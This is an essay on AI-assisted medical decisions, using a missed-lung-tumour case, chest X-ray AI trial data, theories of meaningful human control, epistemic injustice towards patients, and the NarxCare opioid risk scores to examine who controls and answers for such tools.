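# Human control, epistemic injustice and responsibility in AI-assisted medical decisions

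## How AI outputs enter medical decisions

Health systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) at many points in patient care. Software marks suspicious areas on scans, estimates who is likely to get worse, summarises records and suggests diagnoses or treatments. Each such mark, estimate, summary or suggestion is an output. A developer builds the tool, an institution such as a hospital or an insurer buys and runs it, and a clinician uses it for a patient, usually without being able to inspect how the software produced the output. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much control the clinician keeps, who should answer for it when a patient comes to harm, and whether people whose own knowledge conflicts with an output get a fair hearing. Philosophers call it epistemic injustice when someone is wronged in their capacity as a knower.

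### A missed tumour

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. Medical Protection is the trading name of the Medical Protection Society, a UK organisation that helps doctors facing negligence claims.

A 64-year-old man had a dry cough for three months, and his GP sent him for a chest X-ray to rule out cancer. An AI tool screened the X-ray first and highlighted nothing. A consultant radiologist, Dr A, "reassured by the AI review", then looked at the X-ray and reported nothing significant apart from a prominent right hilum, the region where the airway and large vessels enter the lung. Dr A attributed this to an unfolded aorta, a common change in older people. The report recommended no further imaging, so the GP treated the man for possible reflux. His symptoms persisted, and six months later a second X-ray and a CT scan showed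 lung cancer that had spread to his bones. He died a few months later. A later review found that the first X-ray showed an abnormality that should have led to more tests.

Medical Protection wrote the case to argue for a change in liability law, and presumably chose the facts to suit that argument. Even so, Dr A did look before signing off the output, noticed something, and settled on a harmless explanation, which was easier to accept because the AI had marked nothing.

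The nearest real counterpart comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff. Both an AI tool and hospital staff read every X-ray. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients. The time to diagnosis depended heavily on whether the AI tool or the staff had found the first X-ray abnormal.

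| Radiology report | AI output | Patients with cancer | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |

The 33 patients in the first row, about 6% of the total, were in the position of the man with the cough. Their number does not tell how often a radiologist relied on the AI, since both may have missed the same faint shadow independently, and some tumours do not show on an X-ray at all. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a summary from the institution that led the trial, puts the share of lung cancers that X-rays detect at four in five. The 53 patients in the second row had a different misfortune, and a more frequent one: the software flagged the X-ray and the report called it normal. (The flag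 could concern any abnormality, so it did not always point at the tumour.)

### Where a person could have changed the result

Dr A was one of several people whose choices affected how the man's X-ray was read, starting with the software's developer. Image-reading software learns from labelled X-rays, and the developer decides which X-rays to include, who labels them and what counts as an abnormality worth marking. The resulting software detects some abnormalities better than others. In LungIMPACT, expert reviewers re-examined the X-rays on which the software and the radiology report had disagreed, and confirmed an enlarged hilum on 355 of them. The software had detected 186 of these, just over half. Because this figure covers only disputed X-rays, it is not the software's error rate in ordinary use, but it concerns the same region that Dr A explained away. NICE, which advises the NHS on which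 treatments and technologies to use, has also asked for research on whether such software works for patients with scoliosis or severe obesity, whose X-rays are hard to take well, and for younger women who do not smoke.

Next, somebody at the hospital chose this tool over its competitors. A buyer would want to know at least the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A flag on someone without the disease is a false alarm.

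Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals measured the sensitivity and specificity of seven commercial tools on the same 5,235 X-rays, 72 of which showed a lung cancer that doctors later confirmed. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% (15 of the 72 cancers) to 77.8% (56), and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%, according to Hall (2026) in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*. The trade article *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection* reports that the radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 59.7% (43 cancers) and a specificity of 98.6%. A hospital could therefore buy a tool that found more cancers than the radiologists did, or one sold for much the same purpose that found about a third as many. Maiter's team, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, warned that without comparative data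 hospitals risk choosing inferior devices. NICE looked at thirteen products and concluded that the NHS should not use them for clinical decisions until there is better evidence. It let hospitals that already had them continue, provided that they evaluate the software and that a clinician also reviews the X-rays.

An image reader typically computes a score for each X-ray and raises a flag when the score passes a cut-off, the alarm threshold. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but produces more false alarms. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) illustrate one end of this trade-off in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. They ran a commercial tool on 63,083 X-rays from five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, in which the outputs play no part in patients' care. The tool, which was meant to separate normal X-rays from those with any abnormality, had a sensitivity of 97%, and expert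 reviewers found only 31 clinically important misses. But its specificity was 35%, and it called 80% of all the X-rays abnormal. A radiologist learns little from a flag when four in five X-rays have one, and Woznitza and colleagues worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which readers stop trusting the alarms.

Because cancer is rare among these patients, even a cautious threshold produces many false alarms. With the best specificity in Maiter's comparison, 98.4%, a tool would raise about 83 false alarms among the 5,163 patients without a visible cancer, which is more than the number of cancers. The right threshold also depends on the hospital. Researchers quoted in Diagnostic Imaging advise that a site may have to change the threshold after installation, once it knows how common and how severe disease is among its own patients. If nobody does this, a default that no clinician chose will determine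 which patients the tool flags.

Dr A becomes involved only at this stage. The hospital in the example had a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. The familiar danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. How often clinicians do this is an empirical question. NHS Resolution, which runs the NHS's indemnity schemes, tells clinicians in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision, as they would any other test result.

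Whether Dr A was wrong to feel reassured depends on facts about the tool that a radiologist may never have seen. In Maiter's comparison, at least 98.7% of the patients cleared by any given tool had no visible cancer, but 98.6% of all the patients had no visible cancer. A clear output from a tool at the low end of that range therefore adds almost no information. A clear output from a very sensitive tool adds some, but Dr A would have seen the same blank X-ray with either tool.

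The GP had the last chance and, unlike the radiologist, saw the patient. X-rays miss about one lung cancer in five, so a clear report does not rule out cancer in a patient with a persistent cough, and a GP can still request a CT scan. The GP may not have known that an AI tool had screened the X-ray. Medical Protection does not report what the man said about his cough during those six months, or whether anyone had told him to come back if the reflux treatment failed.

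A correct flag would not have been enough to speed up diagnosis either. On days when the LungIMPACT software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without the software, and the wait for a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, blamed the steps after the report, such as telling the patient, booking the scan and finding a clinic slot.

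### Four kinds of tool

How well a clinician can check an AI output depends on what the system provides. An AI system that reads medical images returns a mark or label on an image, and the clinician can check it by looking at the same image, though this takes time and some independence of mind.

A risk score often estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet, such as a patient deteriorating. The clinician cannot check the number by looking at the patient, so she can only compare it with whatever else she knows. Tools that recommend a dose raise a similar problem, which Medical Protection also illustrates with an invented case. A woman of 69 took warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Her practice entered her recent blood tests into an AI tool, the tool recommended a higher dose, and her GP prescribed it. A week later she was in hospital with a bleed that needed surgery.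 She had told the practice about a recent bout of diarrhoea and vomiting, which can upset the effect of warfarin, but the blood tests are the only input to the tool that Medical Protection mentions.

Language models return text, such as a summary of a long record, a note of a consultation, a draft reply to a patient or a suggested diagnosis. To check a summary properly, a clinician has to go back to the material it was meant to save her from reading. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that tools that transcribe consultations tend to fall into a lower-risk class of device because they make no autonomous decisions. Medical Protection points out that these tools still shape the record and the reasoning based on it. A language model that accepts images cannot simply replace a dedicated image reader. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six such models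 on 247 X-rays with lung nodules. The best model had a sensitivity of 27% and the worst less than 1%. The test used one small set of images and did not directly compare the models with dedicated software.

Some tools act without a clinician reviewing each case. NHS Resolution describes a range from assistive systems, which support a clinician's decision, to autonomous ones, which make recommendations or decisions without direct human oversight. The LungIMPACT software was autonomous in a limited sense when it reordered the queue, although a trained reader still reported every X-ray. A hospital could also let a tool file the X-rays it classifies as clear without a radiologist opening them. Another hospital might use identical software to help radiologists read images, so whether a tool is autonomous depends on how the institution uses it.

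### How many clinicians use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of doctors in the United States, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. According to its report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on AI use named at least one use in their practice, 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered, and 19% reported none. The 72% is nearly double the 38% of 2023, but the comparison is not exact because the AMA lengthened its list of possible uses from 15 to 17. All the answers are physicians' own accounts. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, stated that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 2023 figure, and press reports repeated this. In the survey report, however, the 81% is labelled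 "any awareness or use" and includes the 9% who were unsure.

Most of this use involves working with text rather than reading X-rays. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Physicians also used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), document visits and billing codes (28%) and summarise charts (28%). Only 17% reported using it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures combine all specialties, however, and can hide large differences between them. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* counts radiologists and clinical oncologists among the leading users of AI in the NHS. The example of the missed tumour therefore comes from a specialty where these tools are well established, whereas the typical American physician is more likely to encounter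 AI as text.

### Kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for the man's late diagnosis can be moral, professional or legal. Moral responsibility concerns whether Dr A, or a developer who knew that the tool performed poorly around the hilum, deserves blame. Professional responsibility concerns the duties of a role. A radiologist owes each patient a competent reading and must account for it to an employer and a regulator, whatever software was running. Legal responsibility, or liability, determines who must compensate the patient or his family.

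Legal liability does not always match blame. A hospital may have to pay for a mistake that nobody deserves much blame for, and courts may never award damages against a developer who does deserve blame. Medical Protection relies on this distinction in the warfarin case. It accepts that the GP keeps clinical responsibility for the prescription but argues that the developer should share the liability.

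The man with the cough had a qualified human in the loop who did look at his X-ray. It is harder to say whether anybody controlled the decision, because that depends on what control requires beyond the power to approve or reject. Whether his GP should have weighed the cough against the report depends on whose knowledge counts, and how much, when a person and an output disagree. Researchers have measured how often checks like Dr A's catch the error. When the check fails, as it did here, the remaining question is who is responsible for the harm: the developer, the hospital, the radiologist, the GP, or possibly no one.

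## What makes human control meaningful

Philosophers and lawyers use "meaningful human control" to mean control sufficient to preserve human agency and responsibility. This requires more than the power to approve or reject an AI tool's output. Dr A, a consultant radiologist, had that power in full and could have written that the hilum looked suspicious and recommended a CT scan, but having this power did not help the patient.

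The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats wanted humans to remain in control of decisions to kill, and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that nobody had explained the phrase in enough detail for engineers and lawmakers to derive rules from it. They thought it clear, though, that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more. She may have too little information or too few options, as when her whole job is to push a button when a light goes on. She may also misjudge what the machine can do. Dr A could rewrite the report, but probably had no say in the choice of software or its alarm threshold, and may not have known how often it missed an abnormal hilum.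 Clinicians notice the same problem. A nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* wanted to know why a system does something and also "what I can do if I disagree".

### An idea from the free will debate

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wanted to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argued that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it, meaning the process by which she decides, is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

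A mechanism responds to reasons if it can recognise strong reasons for or against an action and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. For example, an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street who needs help. He knows he ought to go out, but his fear keeps him indoors, so the mechanism behind his behaviour is not responsive enough. Responsiveness depends on how the mechanism would behave in other circumstances, whether or not he could bring them about.

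A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. This means she sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her because of this, and she has good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made a random process her own and cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the mechanism is not her own because somebody else put it there.

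Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a single mind, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to other people and to machines. The mechanism behind the missed tumour would then include the developer's training images, the software and its threshold, Dr A's reading, the report and the GP who acted on it. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition on this larger system, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

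### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation, however much software or equipment stands between the people and the effects. The system must detect the facts that matter, act as the relevant people's reasons require, and change its behaviour when the facts or reasons change.

For the part about facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a tool that looks for tumours on X-rays, it comes to two conditionals:

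- If there were a visible tumour, the tool would flag the X-ray.
- If there were no visible tumour, the tool would not flag it.

Sensitivity is evidence for the first conditional and specificity for the second, but the conditionals are stricter than any test result because they also apply in circumstances the test did not cover. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an X-ray tool that had learned to recognise something that merely accompanies tumours at one hospital could do well there and badly elsewhere. A system does not have to be perfect to meet the condition, but someone has to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be for its purpose.

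One missed tumour therefore does not prove that tracking failed. If the hospital had bought the least sensitive tool in Maiter's comparison, the software would clearly have tracked poorly, but the software was only one part of the system. The six months after the report are better evidence of failure. The cough persisted, which the GP, Dr A and the patient would presumably all have accepted as a reason for a scan, but no scan followed. This is a failure whether or not the GP knew about the cough, because a system in which nobody learns that symptoms have persisted is not responding to them.

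### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, deploy or use the system, who meets two requirements at once:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

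The tracing condition takes its name from cases like that of the drunk driver. He cannot control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink. When complex machines are involved, responsibility can trace back to someone else. A pilot ought to check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let her act as she should in an emergency. But she has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if she could not have found the fault, the responsibility may be theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

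Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. In one of their examples, programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept responsibility for these decisions but overestimate what the weapon can do. As a result, nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. The same could happen with X-ray software. The developer's engineers know that the software often misses an enlarged hilum and count on the radiologist to catch it, while Dr A accepts responsibility for the report but takes a clear output to mean more than it does. If the hospital also had a head of imaging who had tested the tool on local patients and accepted responsibility for its use, the tracing condition would be met, even if Dr A knew nothing of the tool's limits.

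### Meeting one condition and failing the other

Suppose a developer carefully tuned an X-ray tool on patients like those at a particular hospital, and the tool keeps flagging the right people. The engineers have since left the company, nobody at the hospital understands the software, and each department assumes another is in charge of it. The patients do well, so tracking holds, at least for now, but tracing fails. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the system is therefore not under meaningful human control. They compare such systems to people who are being manipulated, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than their own.

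Suppose the head of imaging knows that the software is unreliable for patients with severe scoliosis, and accepts that she must answer for what happens to them. The hospital's computer system automatically files their X-rays like all the others, and she has no authority to change it. The tracing condition, as worded, is met, but tracking fails for these patients. A better algorithm would be one remedy, but changing the surroundings may work just as well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the hospital could send these X-rays straight to a radiologist.

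### Medical versions

In medicine, unlike in warfare, the person affected by a decision is supposed to take part in it. Matthias Braun and colleagues (2021) proposed that human control over clinical decision support has three elements: a human who is legally accountable for the decision, control over who may use patients' data and for what, and the clinician's authority to defer to an output or depart from it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, consider this too general, because it offers no way to tell whether clinicians really control the particular tool they use. The case of the missed tumour supports their criticism. Dr A was accountable for the report and free to depart from the output, so a hospital that checked for those two elements would have found nothing wrong.

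*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023), a systematic review, shows how little content the term had in medicine at the time. The reviewers found 42 health-related publications that used it, up to September 2021. Of these, 28 gave it no more than a paragraph or two, and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. The reviewers also coded 168 passages for who is supposed to do what, but most did not specify. Those that did described clinicians as the people in control 25 times, patients five times and designers four times. Designers appeared more often (19 times) as people who make control possible for others. Few passages considered who should judge whether control exists, and those pointed to executive authorities.

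Hille and colleagues therefore propose distinguishing between enabling control, enacting it and evaluating it. In the example of the missed tumour, the developer and the hospital should have enabled control and Dr A should have enacted it. The later review of the X-ray established that there had been an abnormality, but it did not evaluate whether anyone had been in a position to control the tool. In a shorter piece, *Outgrowing the infancy?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) warn that a hospital or developer could label a product as under meaningful human control (MHC) without changing anything, which they call "MHC-washing" by analogy with greenwashing. They also insist that even real control would not make it responsible to use a tool in a given setting.

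*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) starts from Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma's view that medicine has an internal morality. On this view, medicine's duties follow from its purpose, the good of the sick person, to which clinicians publicly commit themselves. Pellegrino holds that a clinician has to work out what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI tools help with the diagnosis and the list of treatments. Deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom, because the clinician has to fit the evidence to the patient's values and circumstances.

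Meaningful human control is then the institutional arrangement that leaves the clinician room to exercise this wisdom. It has five requirements:

- Clinical judgement takes priority over the output.
- Nobody forces clinicians to follow an automated pathway.
- Outputs are traceable and explainable.
- Clinicians and institutions are open with patients about the use of AI.
- Clinicians retain their authority, including over the selection of tools.

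Omeljančiuk and colleagues contrast this with formal oversight, which may guarantee a way to override the software even when the hospital is run so that overriding it takes a lot of time, staff and extra tests.

This proposal relies almost entirely on the clinician. Dr A's judgement did take priority over the output, but it was mistaken. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that clinicians make mistakes, and they hold that a clinician has a duty to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors, though not to defer to it. But the right to make the final decision does not help a radiologist recognise when the output, or her own first impression, is wrong. They also ground clinical responsibility in the face-to-face encounter, which fits radiology poorly because a radiologist may never meet the patient. Their advice that radiologists should interpret the image in light of the clinical question and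 the patient's history is more useful here. For Dr A, that would have meant giving more weight to three months of coughing.

### Whose reasons count

Suppose a hospital has to set the flagging threshold of its X-ray tool. The manager sees a long queue for CT scans and wants fewer flags, the radiologist is tired of false alarms, and a man with a cough wants a scan. Each possible threshold tracks somebody's reasons, and the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should prevail.

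Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left this open, requiring only that the reasons be human. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, since the weapon does what she wants and she understands what she is doing. Similarly, a manager who knowingly installed a tool that misses most cancers, because it was cheap, might count as in control. Defenders don't see this as a problem, because they hold that control is necessary for a good system but not sufficient, and that in such a case at least one person is plainly to blame.

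That reply does not help a hospital that wants to do the right thing. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio go further and distinguish relevant reasons from dominant ones, which prevail because powerful people hold them. In a clinic, they argue, patients and clinicians are relevant agents. They also borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own standards, and object to managers who judge care mainly by its cost. (They conclude that tracking depends on epistemic justice, which is a further claim and needs its own argument.)

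The distinction readily excludes the reasons of a manager who only wants to save money. It is harder to apply to the manager with the CT queue, because every scan for a low-risk patient delays someone else's, and that other patient's health is also a medical reason. It also does not settle a disagreement between a patient and a clinician, because both have relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the underlying values. Their account shows where such a dispute lies, but resolving it requires medical ethics.

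### Whether control can be measured

If a system must respond "demonstrably and verifiably", somebody must be able to test whether it does. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt at such a test, proposed measuring how much control people feel they have, whether the joint decisions of human and machine comply with ethical guidelines, and whether those decisions match the person's own moral values. The experiment mainly explored the feeling of control. Seven health professionals assigned simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, a ward or home treatment, with too few beds for everyone. A software agent either advised them, divided the patients with them, or decided alone using values they had stated beforehand. No validated questionnaire on control existed, so the researchers wrote their own statements and relied mostly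 on interviews.

With the advisory agent, the professionals reported adequate control and a strong sense of responsibility. But when the advice differed from their own opinion, many changed their decision. They thought the advice represented what doctors in general would do ("all those other doctors probably know best"), although it came from the answers of ten people without medical expertise. The participants therefore felt in control while misunderstanding the system in the way the tracing condition is meant to exclude. A simulation with seven participants is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that a feeling of control is poor evidence of control. The participants also felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences of decisions emerged much later, as with a missed tumour.

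A more direct test of tracking would be to change one relevant fact and see whether the decision changes. A hospital could give radiologists the same X-ray with and without a note of a persistent cough, and with and without a clear AI output. Such a test would cover a few facts at a time, and the hospital would first have to decide which facts should affect the decision. The defenders say an advantage of tracking and tracing is that designers can turn them into system requirements, and engineers and philosophers have begun to specify them in technical terms. This work is at an early stage in medicine. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio based their own assessment of a medical tool on argument and published reports, and did not measure tracking.

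### Control without anyone in control

Tracking is a property of the whole system, so one might object that a system could respond to all the right reasons even if no individual could change what it does. A large screening programme could be like this, since developers, committees, radiologists and GPs each contribute a little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that control does not require anyone to be close to the decision, and that tracing guarantees at least one person who understands the system and knows that others may hold her responsible.

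But a person can understand a system without being able to change it. The head of imaging who could not change the automatic filing met the tracing condition as worded, yet it would be odd to say that she controlled anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write elsewhere in their paper that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent bad outcomes. If that is part of the condition, she fails it, which is the more sensible result.

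Pozzi and Santoni de Sio tighten the account further for medicine by arguing that physicians themselves need to have meaningful control. They argue that tracing responsibility to just any human in the chain, such as a lawmaker, is not enough, because lawmakers cannot answer for what happens between a clinician, a patient and a tool. A knowledgeable head of imaging therefore no longer suffices if the radiologists do not understand the tool they use. This requirement brings the account closer to that of Omeljančiuk and colleagues.

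Hille and colleagues discuss work on surgical robots by Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues, who hold that a surgeon lacks meaningful control if they approve a robot's action without the time or grounds for an informed judgement. Yet Ficuciello and colleagues also suggest that surgeons may have to give up such control in some emergencies, when the patient would do better if the robot acted alone.

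## How patients' knowledge is discounted, and the case of opioid risk scores

A health system can respond to a patient's reasons only if someone in it takes in what the patient knows. The man with the cough knew it had lasted for months, and the woman on warfarin had told her practice about the diarrhoea and vomiting. The philosopher Miranda Fricker described in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) how people can unfairly lose their standing as knowers, and most writers on epistemic injustice in medicine use her terms.

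Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. Pozzi (2023) points out in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* that clinicians often underestimate women's pain, partly because of a stereotype that women are emotional and quick to complain. Pozzi accepts that a physician may disregard what a patient says if there are good grounds for distrusting the patient.

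Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people are at a disadvantage in making sense of their experience because the shared concepts for it are missing. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, a mother who had it could not name what was wrong, and she and others might take her symptoms for a failure to be a good mother. Pozzi (2023) explains in *Automated opioid risk scores* that medicine lacked the concept because biomedical research had marginalised women. Fricker holds that nobody in particular commits this kind of injustice. It can also occur when a concept exists but its accepted definition does not fit the person. Fricker's example is a gay boy growing up with the 1950s idea of homosexuality.

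Fricker also describes epistemic objectification, which means treating a person as a source of data and not as someone who can tell others what they know. Every patient is partly a source of data. A clinician can take a patient's temperature, for example, without asking for the patient's opinion of it. But the clinician wrongs the patient by treating them only as a source of data, as the GP in the warfarin case may have done by relying on the blood tests alone.

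Patients may also silence themselves. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls it testimonial smothering when a speaker limits her testimony to what she expects the hearer to take in. For example, someone with chronic pain might not mention that she has seen two other doctors, for fear of sounding like a drug seeker, so her clinician misses this information without having disbelieved her.

### Illness and credibility before AI

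Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd (2014) argued that ill people are especially vulnerable to both forms of injustice. Others tend to presume that an ill person is confused or emotionally unstable, which lowers her credibility before she speaks. Much of the experience of illness is also hard to put into words, and medicine has few shared concepts for it. Clinicians largely decide what counts as evidence. Their training justifies part of this privilege, such as the authority to interpret a CT scan.

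Some of the best-known evidence of prejudice concerns race and pain. Kelly Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked white laypeople, medical students and residents about supposed biological differences between Black and white people. *Dosing Discrimination* (Oliva 2022) reports that about 73% of the laypeople and 50% of the medical trainees endorsed at least one false belief, for instance that Black people have thicker skin or less sensitive nerve endings. These beliefs predicted racial bias in pain ratings and less accurate treatment recommendations. This prejudice affects care but doesn't have to involve doubting anyone's honesty, because a trainee could consider a Black patient sincere and still assume that his pain is milder than he reports.

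In focus groups that Oliva describes, most chronic pain patients, whatever their gender, ethnicity or age, said they had felt disrespected, distrusted or suspected of seeking drugs. She adds that patients who feel distrusted are less open about their symptoms, as Dotson's account would predict.

The psychiatrists Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim (2023) accept that epistemic injustice can occur in psychiatry, but they think most accusations of it are unfounded and doubt that the concept adds much to existing standards of good practice. Psychiatrists sometimes have to disbelieve patients. If a man in a manic episode insists that his business will make him a billionaire by Friday, a psychiatrist who doubts him is responding to evidence and may be protecting the man's savings.

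Awais Aftab, another psychiatrist, has defended the concept against them. One reason to keep it is that a clinician with good grounds for doubting one statement may go on to doubt everything the patient says. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, describe a stereotype that people with mental illness are unreliable, which leads clinicians to treat their testimony as irrelevant or confused. But Kious and colleagues are right that disbelief alone does not prove injustice. A critic also has to show that the patient deserved more credibility and that the clinician withheld it for a bad reason.

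### Kathryn's risk scores

Both of Pozzi's 2023 papers centre on Kathryn, a woman whose story the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in 2021. Kathryn has endometriosis, which causes her severe abdominal pain that oral opioids mostly kept under control. In July 2020, hospital staff gave her opioids for severe pain and discharged her a couple of days later, still unwell. Someone told her that she was probably unaware of "how high some risk scores are in your chart". Her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient because of the scores, and pharmacies turned her away.

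Kathryn knew that she had never misused drugs. She eventually worked out that prescriptions for strong medication for her sick pets had probably counted towards her scores. According to Pozzi, this did not help her, because she could find no way to clear her record and no physician willing to prescribe what she needed.

Elizabeth Amirault describes a similar experience in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. In August 2022, she was waiting for an MRI at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, before a hip replacement, and told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. She remembers him answering, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had never heard of a Narx Score.

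### What the prescriber sees

All American states have authorised prescription drug monitoring programmes (PDMPs), which are databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. For each prescription, the pharmacy reports the drug, the quantity, how many days it should last, the date, the prescriber, and the patient's name, address and date of birth. NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), turns these records into graphs and scores. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) shows a typical report, with scores and warning indicators near the top, followed by a timeline of prescriptions, graphs of the doses, and lists of prescriptions, prescribers and pharmacies. Each state decides which of these appear.

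To compare different opioids, the software converts each prescription into an equivalent daily dose of morphine:

daily dose = conversion factor × strength × quantity ÷ days' supply

For example, if a pharmacy dispenses sixty 10 mg tablets to last 15 days, and the drug has a conversion factor of 1.5, the prescription counts as 60 mg of morphine a day. This figure is based only on what the pharmacy dispensed. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the reports contain no information about how a patient uses the medication, so tablets that a patient never takes would still count in full.

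The report can contain four scores, each from 000 to 999. Three are Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, which rank the patient's use against that of other people in the state's database. According to the *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019), they depend on the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies, the morphine-equivalent dose and overlapping prescriptions. The last digit of each Narx Score is the number of active prescriptions, so a patient with a score of 452 has two.

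The fourth, the Overdose Risk Score, comes from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Bamboo Health says that the model has ten inputs, all from the state's database, and that about 90% of patients score below 400. The company also says that the score only compares a patient's record with the records of people who died of an overdose, and does not predict whether the patient will die of one.

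This claim is more modest than the one in the *NarxCare Product Sheet*, which advertised "Predictive Risk Scores" for outcomes including overdose and addiction. A busy prescriber who sees a high number labelled "overdose risk" will probably read it as a prediction anyway. The Florida Department of Health's *About NarxCare* describes the scores as an "objective measure", which is unlikely to encourage anyone to question them.

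### The dispute over the data

Nobody disputes that NarxCare uses the number of prescribers and pharmacies. Critics and the company disagree about much of the rest.

| Information about the patient | Oliva | *NarxCare Product Sheet* | Bamboo Health's FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | Used in several states | "Criminal justice data" possible | Never included |
| History of sexual trauma | Used in several states | Not mentioned | Never included |
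| Medical claims and health records | Used | Possible | Never included |
| Payment method | Used | Not mentioned | Not used |
| Distance travelled | Used | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The company's denial that NarxCare "ever" contained criminal or medical data is hard to reconcile with its product sheet. The sheet states in the present tense that the predictive scores incorporate data from outside the PDMP, and uses "may" only for the examples. This makes it harder to read the sheet as a list of data that states might choose to add. Appriss also owned a criminal justice data business until selling it in 2021, so the critics' suspicion was reasonable. The sheet does not list history of sexual trauma, so the evidence against the company is weaker for that input.

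Bamboo Health's account is probably correct for the current product. The 2024 manual describes NarxCare as analysing PDMP data, as the company now does in public. Pozzi argues that NarxCare disadvantages women because they are more likely to report sexual abuse, but the current version may not use that information. However, the company has not ruled out using distance travelled, which anyone could calculate from the addresses in the database. Oliva points out that this would count against people in rural areas. For example, Wyoming had no methadone clinic when she wrote, so residents who needed methadone for opioid addiction had to leave the state.

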